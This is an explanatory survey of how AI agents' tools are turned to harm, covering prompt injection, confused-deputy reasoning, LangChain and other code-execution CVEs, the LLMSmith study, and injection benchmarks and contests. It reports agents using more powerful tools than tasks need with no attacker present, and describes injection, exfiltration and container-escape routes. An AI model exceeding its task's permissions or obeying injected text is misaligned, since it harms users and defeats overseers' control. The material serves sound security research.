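# How AI agents' access to tools is turned to harm, and what published vulnerabilities in agent software show

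## Agents, tools and permissions: the background

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that other software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching a mailbox, writing a file, paying an invoice or starting another program. Developers call each function that performs such an action a tool. A tool call is a structured request that triggers a tool by giving its name and arguments. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, plans over several steps, invokes tools or code, and updates its state from the results. This definition excludes chatbots that only converse.

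Access to tools makes an agent both useful and dangerous. If an assistant can send mail for its owner, a stranger who finds a way to steer it can use it to send mail too. The software around the model also has ordinary bugs. Tool-abuse escalation is any use of an agent's tools for actions beyond what the user's task requires. Researchers have studied it rather little. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, about 66% dealt mainly with inputs to the model, such as hostile prompts, and four (4.7%) dealt mainly with the resulting actions (misused tools, injected code and escapes from isolation). The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since a paper on hostile prompts that lead to tool misuse may count only under prompts.

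### The agent loop

The program that connects the model to its tools is the agent framework. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe essentially the same cycle:

1. The framework sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description in plain language and a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts.
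2. The model replies with an answer or with one or more tool calls.
3. The framework reads the name and arguments out of each tool call and runs the matching code. Programmers call this dispatching.
4. The framework appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." It outputs a request, and the developer's code carries it out. For a few tools, such as web search, the vendor's servers do this instead.

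Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, put one pass through the loop into symbols. With the notation slightly simplified, let $S$ be the developer's instructions, $U$ the user's request and $T$ the set of tools. The model's reasoning $r$ picks a tool $f$ from $T$ and arguments $p$. The framework runs the tool and gets an output $O$, and a further step of the model, $\rho$, turns everything into the response $R$:

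$$(f, p) = r(S, U, T), \qquad O = f(p), \qquad R = \rho\big((f, p),\, O\big).$$

The functions $r$ and $\rho$ represent the language model, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. The middle equation represents conventional software, which runs with real permissions on a real machine and can have any of the usual flaws.

### One channel for instructions and data

The model receives everything in this loop as text in a single sequence. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's service combines the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into one system prompt (the opening text that sets the model's behaviour). OpenAI likewise inserts tool definitions into the system message. Tool results join the same sequence, though the companies label them differently. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return them inside a message with the role "user", in a block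 marked as a tool result, while one of OpenAI's interfaces has a separate "tool" role. If the agent opens an email from a stranger, the stranger's sentences join the same sequence as the owner's request.

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that input can't become a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

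Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems. The attacker does not need direct access to the victim's assistant and can simply leave text in a web page or an email that the assistant will later retrieve. David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that reads a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it.

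Developers can mark off untrusted text with delimiters and warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space without an enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out future designs that enforce a separation, and it does not show that attacks usually work.

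Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause of prompt injection inside the models. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained classifiers to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. On other text, the classifiers responded more to how a passage sounded than to its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

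Hostile text also stays in an agent's context. As *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out, an agent passes its entire context to the model at every step, so one hostile document can affect every later tool call.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If nobody can guarantee which tool calls a model will make, much depends on what the tools allow. The relevant rule is least privilege, a design principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check of authority at every access to every object.

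The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose agents. An administrator can work out a payroll program's permissions in advance because it does one job, but an assistant may get a calendar question and then a software fault. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that any fixed set of permissions wide enough for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what a particular task requires.

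Excess permission becomes dangerous when someone else can direct its use. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the original example, a story Hardy calls "nearly true", about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in a file in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

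Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. A special check for the billing file would miss the next sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody granted the compiler its licence. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who started it, and had no way to specify which applied to a given file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can get to act for them. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorises access to it. A user could give the compiler a ticket for their own file, but would have none for the billing file.

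An agent that reads mail is in the compiler's position, because it has its owner's authority and receives text from anyone who knows the address. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks the classical fix is not available for them. He has a point, because the confusion at Tymshare came through one argument, a file name, and a better kind of argument removed it. In a language model, text in the context can influence which tool the model picks, which arguments it fills in, and whether it makes a call at all. Capabilities can still restrict what the agent can reach, but they cannot show whose purpose a permitted call serves.

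### Escalation as a set of excess actions

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, who also built a defence called SEAgent, define privilege escalation as any agent action beyond those minimally required to fulfil the user's intent. The definition is easiest to see with sets. Let $A$ be all the actions the agent can take and $N(q)$ the minimal set that the user's request $q$ requires. The excess is

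$$E(q) = A \setminus N(q),$$

that is, everything in $A$ that is not in $N(q)$. If $D(q)$ is the set of actions the agent actually performs, escalation has occurred when $D(q) \cap E(q) \neq \varnothing$: at least one performed action lies in the excess. An action here means a tool together with its arguments, or a message to another agent. Mailing a report to one's manager and mailing it to a stranger are therefore different actions, even though they use the same tool.

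An AI office assistant might be able to read and send mail, read files and run code. Its owner might ask it for an on-screen summary of one message.

| Tool | What the task needs | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Opening that message | Every other message in the mailbox |
| Read files | Nothing | Every file the account can open |
| Send mail | Nothing | Any text, to any address |
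| Run code | Nothing | Any program the account may run |

Even before anything goes wrong, $N(q)$ has a single element and $E(q)$ is nearly all of $A$. The rows of the table also interact. An assistant that can both read and send can send private text to outsiders. Code running with the account's permissions can usually open files without the file tool, so removing that tool but keeping the code tool shrinks the excess less than it appears to from the table. An assistant with only the mail reader could still open the other messages.

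Ji and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies $N(q)$, but acknowledge that in practice it is often unknown in advance. If the owner asks the assistant to do whatever a message requires, nobody can write down $N(q)$ until someone has read the message, which is the untrusted text. The definition also doesn't match harm exactly. It counts opening a neighbouring message to check a date as escalation, even though this harms nobody, and it misses a hostile message that corrupts the summary without causing any excess action.

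Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with no attacker present. They built 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and checked that any of the six could do the job. In one example, the user asks a question that a calendar reader can answer, but the agent also has access to a workspace-wide tool that opens mail and files. Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of tasks while an adequate narrow one remained untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

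Models turned to powerful tools more often after temporary errors. GPT-5.2 used one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and the tasks were simulations, so the percentages may not apply to agents in use at the end of 2026. The results do show that an agent can exceed its task without anyone attacking it.

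### Three routes to harm

An agent's tools can end up doing damage in three ways, and the repair differs for each.

**Misuse of granted tools** requires no software bug. A message can lead the office assistant to forward another message to an outsider while every component works as its developers built it. Because there may be no faulty code to fix, the remedy has to be to give the agent fewer permissions or check each tool call.

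**A bug that widens the model's power** is in the framework or in a tool. Suppose the developer gives the model only a mail reader, but the mail reader's code passes the model's argument to an operation that can run programs. Security engineers call such an operation a sink, meaning one that does damage if an attacker controls its input. The model, and anyone whose text influences it, can then run programs, although the tool list includes no tool for that. A patch can fix the bug if it treats the model's output as untrusted. This is what Microsoft meant in 2026 when it said that the model is not a security boundary.

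**A bug that exposes the tools** lets an outsider call them directly. The server that runs the tools accepts requests from the network without checking who sent them. Training the model to resist hostile text would not help, because the attack bypasses the model.

Attacks can combine these routes. Gasmi and colleagues ran 3,250 attack scenarios against seven models. Some scenarios used a single technique, while others combined prompt injection with conventional software attacks. The chained attacks, which went through several components in turn, succeeded in 91% to 96% of cases against default configurations in 2025.

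### Advisories, identifiers and scores

Most public knowledge of bugs in agent software comes from advisories, which are notices that describe a vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The software's maintainers or the researchers who found the flaw usually publish them. Four other records refer to the same flaws.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability. The CVE Program's *About CVE* says that each vulnerability has one record, so that people in different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same problem. By the program's count, more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries assign the numbers. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that these organisations do not help to patch vulnerabilities. A CVE number therefore does not mean that a fix exists.

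A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a type of mistake, which thousands of CVE records can share. Hardy's confused deputy is CWE-441. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, mainly by how easily an attacker can reach it and how much damage an attack could do. Even a base score of 9.8 is not evidence that anyone has tried to exploit the flaw.

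CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the US National Vulnerability Database lists all publicly known vulnerabilities with a CVE number, whereas the catalog includes only those that attackers have used. Absence from the catalog is weaker evidence than inclusion about whether a vulnerability has been exploited, because an attack that nobody noticed or reported leaves no entry. The CVE system also suits bugs better than misuse of granted tools, where there may be no defective version to name and no corrected one to install. CVE counts therefore probably understate harm from such misuse.

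## 2022 to 2024: frameworks that ran the model's text as code

Between late 2022 and 2024, several popular agent frameworks ran text written by a language model as code. The affected versions are long out of date, and current frameworks mostly use structured tool calls. But these were among the first widely documented bugs in agent software, and the mistake is easy to see because so little stood between the user's text and the damage. Many of the components went from question to answer in a single pass, so they were not full agents, but agents used the same components.

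### Why a calculator needed a programming language

In 2022, language models often set up the right calculation for a word problem but got the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a short program and a Python interpreter (software that runs programs directly from their text) compute the answer. With OpenAI's Codex as the model, this method beat Google's much larger PaLM-540B by 15 percentage points on a set of maths word problems, even though PaLM reasoned step by step in words.

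Tables of data raised the same difficulty. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, describe how PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about data, handled it. PandasAI put the user's question into a longer prompt that gave the number of rows and columns, and asked the model for Python code that would find the answer. (RCE is remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.)

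LangChain, an open-source agent framework, offered a ready-made component for maths. It put each question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the user's words. One version of the template, in LangChain's *LLM Math*, contains the statement "you can't do math", a warning that the model has a habit of making up specific but wrong answers, and a note that it is now connected to Python. The framework extracted the code from the model's reply, ran it and returned the printed result.

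### The flaw in LangChain's maths component

The design relied on the assumption that a prompt about maths would produce only maths code. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* calls this naive, because the user's words went into the same prompt. Anyone who could type a question into an application built on the component could get the model to write other code, which the component would also run.

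Security analysts study such flaws by tracing a path from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink. This is called source-to-sink analysis. For the maths component the path was:

untrusted text → prompt template → language model → framework function → Python interpreter

The user's question is the source. The template surrounds it with the developers' instructions but removes nothing from it. The model turns the combined text into new text, the framework function extracts the code, and the interpreter runs it. An analyst looks for a check on the data at each step, and early LangChain had no effective one. Its developers had treated the model's output like their own code. NVIDIA advises treating everything a model produces as controlled by anyone who got text into the prompt.

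The flaw received the identifier CVE-2023-29374 in April 2023. GitHub Advisory Database's *LangChain vulnerable to code injection* (2023) lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected and rates the severity 9.8 out of 10. The score is high because an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by another person, and could then read, change or destroy data. The score is for an exposed application, and there is little risk to someone who runs the component on a laptop and types all the questions. An assessment added in February 2025 to the CVE record from MITRE (2023) lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none".

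A third party reported the problem to LangChain in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA, whose security team had found the flaw independently, requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain had not yet dealt with it. One early proposal would have blocked certain operations in the generated code and limited its running time. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* pointed out, while the discussion was still open, that this would make attacks harder but not fix the flaw.

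LangChain then replaced the Python interpreter with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. According to the commit message recorded with LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, the new version scored the same as the old one on a limited maths dataset, which suggests the calculator had never needed a full programming language. NVIDIA lists the exploit it found as fixed from version 0.0.141.

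However, numexpr could run more than mathematical expressions. In September 2023 the GitHub Advisory Database (2023) published CVE-2023-39631, a vulnerability that let an attacker run arbitrary code through numexpr's evaluation function. The security company Miggo traces the flaw to numexpr passing unchecked input to Python's general evaluator. Numexpr 2.8.5 added input checks, and LangChain 0.0.308 made the library optional. In October 2023 LangChain's experimental package added a symbolic maths component that used the same evaluator through another library. The GitLab Advisory Database (2024) listed the resulting vulnerability a year later as *CVE-2024-46946*.

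Other LangChain components had similar flaws. PALChain, which applied the method of Gao and colleagues, ran programs written by the model. Two advisories reported code-execution flaws in it in the summer of 2023, GitHub Advisory Database's *langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) and GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023). NVIDIA also found that an attacker could make one component fetch chosen web addresses from inside the server's network and make another run hostile database commands. LangChain had removed both of these components and the maths component from its core library by the time NVIDIA published its findings.

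### The comparison with SQL injection

When a user asked the database component a question in English, the model wrote an SQL command and the component ran it. Prompt injection could therefore lead to SQL injection. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) found applications built on LangChain highly susceptible to such attacks and proposed four defences.

The software developer Simon Willison drew the parallel with SQL injection when he proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 (Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). Parameterised queries work because SQL has a formal grammar, so the programmer can fix a command's structure in advance and leave a marked gap for the value.

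Willison wanted the same thing for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had an editing model with two such slots, but the model could still follow instructions placed in the data slot. By April 2023 he thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architectures of the time. In a second post, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he quotes another engineer's explanation that SQL injection comes from a mistake in syntax and can be fixed by correcting it, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax to correct.

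Parameterised queries could not protect LangChain's database component, because they protect values inside a fixed command and here the model wrote the command itself. Developers can restore the separation between commands and values by writing the queries themselves and letting the model only choose one and fill in values. NVIDIA recommends using strict parameters for every call to an outside service and running each call with the lowest privilege held by anyone who contributed text to the prompt. These restrictions prevent users from asking questions that the developers did not foresee, and an attacker may still get the model to choose a permitted query for a bad purpose.

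Even an exact fix can take a long time to spread. According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and the flaw became rare in websites only after roughly another decade of breaches and better defaults.

### LLMSmith: eleven frameworks and 51 applications

Liu and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic one of remote code execution in such frameworks. They built a tool, LLMSmith, and applied it to 11 frameworks written in Python, the usual language for this software. The frameworks ranged from Auto-GPT, with 159,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, to one with 18. The researchers picked the frameworks by hand, so the results do not show how common such flaws are across all agent software.

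They define a vulnerable function precisely. Let $I$ be the user's input, $M(I)$ the model's reply to it, and $C$ a piece of runnable code. In slightly simplified notation, a framework function $A$ is vulnerable if

$$A(I) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists E\,\big[\,E(C) \wedge (C \in M(I) \,\vee\, C \in I)\,\big],$$

that is, if calling $A$ on the input leads to some operation $E$ that executes code taken from the model's reply or directly from the input. $E$ is the sink.

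LLMSmith works backwards from the sinks. It finds the files that mention a sink, identifies the functions that call it, then looks for the callers of those functions, and continues until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. It does not track how data changes along the way. That keeps the search fast, but the researchers had to check by hand whether an attacker's input could reach the sink. The search produced 51 call chains, and the researchers could get 44 of them to run arbitrary code. The chains averaged only about two to six functions, depending on the framework, so these flaws were not deep in complicated logic.

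The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in ten of the frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write arbitrary files. Auto-GPT had none, because it ran generated code in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The study led to 13 CVE numbers, six of them with a severity score of 9.8. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives an older figure of 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, which comes from the study's first version.

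An attacker could trigger most of the flaws with a prompt. Three needed only a crafted file or a direct request to the server, not hostile output from a model. Two of those three were in Langflow, a framework that attackers exploited in 2025 and 2026.

To see whether the flaws mattered in practice, the researchers looked for live applications. They searched GitHub for code that used any of six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, and found 453 repositories. After extracting web addresses and discarding broken or irrelevant sites, they had 24 applications with public source code. They found another 27, whose code they mostly could not see, by searching two app directories and social networks for keywords from descriptions of such applications.

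The attacks worked on 17 of these 51 applications. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. In 14 cases an attacker could have taken lasting control of the server, and in four of those, gained full administrator rights. Such an attacker could also harm other visitors, for instance by collecting the files and access keys they submitted. The researchers demonstrated this on a copy they ran themselves.

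The researchers looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so the one-in-three rate is not an estimate for all AI applications of the time. But the rate counts 13 applications that were malfunctioning and ten more that could not run code. Of the other 28, 17 were vulnerable. The attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications whose source code was public, but only three of the other 27.

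Maintainers of eight of the 11 frameworks replied within a day or two, though patches often took much longer. Some application developers had protections in place within two hours, but others had not answered seven of the reports when the paper came out. LangChain, LlamaIndex and the hosting platform Streamlit began to warn users about functions that execute code.

### Text that the agent fetches for itself

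Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a user of the application, so a private assistant with one trusted user would be safe from that attacker. But in February 2023, two months before LangChain's maths flaw had a CVE number, Greshake and colleagues had already shown that an attacker need not be a user. In indirect injection, the assistant itself fetches the hostile text, which can even come from a code repository that a code-completion tool draws on.

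The source in the source-to-sink diagram then becomes everything the agent reads. Greshake and colleagues compare processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, because the text can affect whether and how the model calls other services. If the sink is an interpreter, a web page can in effect supply the program it runs. They also point out that an assistant that can read and send email could spread a hostile message to new victims, like a computer worm. Their evidence is a set of demonstrations on Bing's chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. These show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

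### Removing the sink and guarding it

Some fixes from this period removed the sink, the operation at the end of the path, so generated text could no longer reach it. Others left the sink in place behind a check or barrier, so safety depended on how well that protection worked.

| Fix | Example | Effect on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on generated code | PandasAI's own sandbox | Guarded |
| Restricted evaluator | LangChain's change to numexpr | Intended removal; at first a general evaluator remained inside |
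| Opt-in flag | LangChain's later data-analysis agents | Guarded until the developer switches it on |
| Separate package | LangChain's experimental package | Removed from the core library, unchanged in the new package |
| Container | Auto-GPT | Guarded |
| Execution in the user's browser | Two applications that Liu and colleagues tested | Removed from the server, moved to the browser |

Filters were the least effective defense, because a general-purpose language offers many ways to do the same thing and whoever writes the filter has to foresee all of them. Liu and colleagues also got past the sandbox in PandasAI, whose developers had thought about security more than most.

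An opt-in flag requires developers to acknowledge the danger before the framework will run generated code. This helps developers who did not know that the component ran code, but applications that need the feature are just as exposed as before, because their developers have to turn the flag on.

Moving vulnerable code to another package can even make it look fixed. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, wanted an assistant that could answer questions from its ratings data, and hired the firm Include Security to review the design. The design used LangChain's data-analysis agent, which had a published vulnerability, CVE-2023-39659, and official advice to upgrade. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* says the reviewers found in the code's history that developers had discussed several kinds of sandbox, but an automated assistant had closed the discussions with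 nothing resolved. LangChain then announced that it was deprecating the agent, but it had actually moved the code to the experimental package with the flaw intact. Two vulnerability databases listed the problem as fixed. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed an interpreter and began to try other approaches.

Isolation was more effective, but it had drawbacks. Auto-GPT's containers stopped the attacks that worked on other frameworks, but they slowed it down, and other researchers had earlier found a way out of the container through a configuration file that the agent could overwrite (CVE-2023-37273). Running the code in the user's browser protects the server, and Liu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental solution. That is true for the attacker they had in mind, who would only be attacking their own browser. If the hostile text comes from a document that an innocent user has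 opened, the code runs in that user's browser, and the browser's built-in isolation has to contain the damage. Running code in the browser also supports fewer libraries and can make an application very slow to load the first time.

The best fix for the calculator was to limit it to what it needed to do. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* page now recommends replacing the old component with a small calculator tool, which takes a single mathematical expression from the model and passes it to numexpr. This only works when the task is narrow. A data-analysis agent that has to answer any question about any table needs something close to a full programming language, so its developers can only guard the point where the model's code runs.

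### Whether the pattern persists

Few vulnerabilities in AI-related software depend on a model to be exploited, but those that do tend to be severe. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,888 vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, taken from databases that cover such software. Five reviewers found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a model. In 20 of these the software ran code or expressions that the model had generated, and in seven more it ran generated database queries. Just over half of the 41 were critical, the highest severity class. The reviewers excluded doubtful cases, so 41 may be an undercount.

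Microsoft's framework Semantic Kernel again passed model-generated text to an interpreter in 2026, whereas the attackers who exploited Langflow in 2025 sent their code directly to the server without going through a model. The database version of this flaw also persists. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot that can read every table and run any type of SQL statement, and that is open to visitors who have no direct access to the database.

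## 2024 to 2026: measuring how often agents are turned against their users

The 2023 demonstrations of indirect injection did not show how often such attacks would work. From 2024, researchers built tests to measure this. Most of the tests cover misuse of tools the agent has been given, and measure whether hostile text can lead the model to make a harmful tool call.

### How a test works

Researchers build a simulated workplace, such as an inbox, a calendar and a bank account filled with invented data, and write tools that let the agent read and change it. They give the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's appointments. Then they put hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email, so that the agent reads it while doing the task. When the agent has finished, a program checks the workplace to see whether the attack succeeded, for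 instance whether money has left the account.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed checks of this kind to judge outcomes rather than a second language model, which might be fooled by the same text that fools the agent.

Two rates summarise the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the attacker succeeds}}{\text{cases run}}$$

$$\text{task success rate} = \frac{\text{user tasks the agent completes correctly}}{\text{user tasks it receives}}$$

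An attack success rate means little on its own. An agent that never does anything has a rate of zero. A weak model can also look secure because it is unable to carry out the attacker's instructions, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes checking for inability by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from its user. If the agent fails at that too, the failed attack is weak evidence of security.

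### Two benchmarks from 2024

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Every request needs a tool that returns text outsiders can edit, such as reviews of a doctor. Thirty of the instructions harm the user directly, for example by making a payment or unlocking a door, and the other 32 steal private data and email it to the attacker. Each case assumes the agent has already called the right tool and received text containing the attacker's instruction, and tests what the agent does next.

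GPT-4, set up as an agent through written instructions, carried out the attack in 24% of cases. The rate rose to 47% when the researchers put a fixed, more forceful preface before the hostile text. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained specifically to call tools carried out the attack in about 7% of cases under both conditions. In the data-theft cases, the instruction-based GPT-4 fetched the data about a third of the time. Once it had the data, it sent it out in 98% of cases.

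AgentDojo is closer to real use, because the agent has to find its own way through the task, sometimes with as many as 18 tool calls. It has four simulated workplaces (an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing tasks and goals within each workplace gives

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

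security cases. The benchmark has grown since, and by June 2026 it offered more than 900 combinations.

The 2024 models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attacker. Against GPT-4o, a generic hostile message succeeded in 45.8% of cases, and in 47.7% when it correctly named both the user and the model. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, under 25%, for the best-performing agents. Success rates varied widely between attacks. Those in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time, probably because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One travel attack, which required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal details, never succeeded.

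Of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tried on GPT-4o, a simple tool filter was particularly effective. The model chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and could use only those. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, because many user tasks required only reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. The filter could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

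### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attack texts becomes a less useful test over time. Developers can train a model on it or tune a defence until it blocks every text in the set, but real attackers will write different ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew a defence was in place and kept revising their attempts. Some of these attackers were programs that generated candidate texts, scored them against the defended model, kept the most promising and tried again. Others were people in an online contest with more than 500 participants. Some of the defences dealt with prompt injection and others with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

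Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that mark off untrusted text or repeat the user's request, attack success rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

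These percentages don't measure the same thing as AgentDojo's. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, more feedback than an outsider would get. They warn against ranking the defences by the results, because the test conditions differed. An ordinary criminal may not make the same effort, and Nasr and colleagues still think that detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, are useful against unsophisticated attempts. But the gap between 2% and 96% for the same model means that a low score on fixed attacks is poor evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

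### Public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Their attempts, about 1.8 million in total, produced over 62,000 violations of the rules the agents were supposed to follow. Indirect injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

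The overall average, again counted per user session, was 12.7%. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, so comparing two published rates can be very misleading if they measure different things.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One try produced violations for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries brought most models close to 100%. Those attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection of attacks.

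A second Gray Swan contest focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In nearly all scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also gave the user no sign of what had happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents calling ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a graphical interface (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

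Only 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but there was at least one success in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks. Contestants had the unusual advantages of reading the conversation before writing the hostile text and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger. But each attack had to work in a single turn, with no chance to adjust to the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

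### Figures from the second half of 2026

Developers now publish results of this kind in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model, but the tests differ too much to rank the models by their results.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026. On Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. When the model worked as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so protections around the model may have contributed to it.

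OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are from an update of 3 August 2026, covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, one of three GPT-5.6 models. In the indirect tests, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not estimates of how likely a customer is to suffer a breach.

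Safeguards outside the model can considerably reduce attackers' success rate. VentureBeat reports that in one test setting, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, 17.8% of the time with one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Of the three developers VentureBeat compared, only Anthropic had published results both with and without safeguards.

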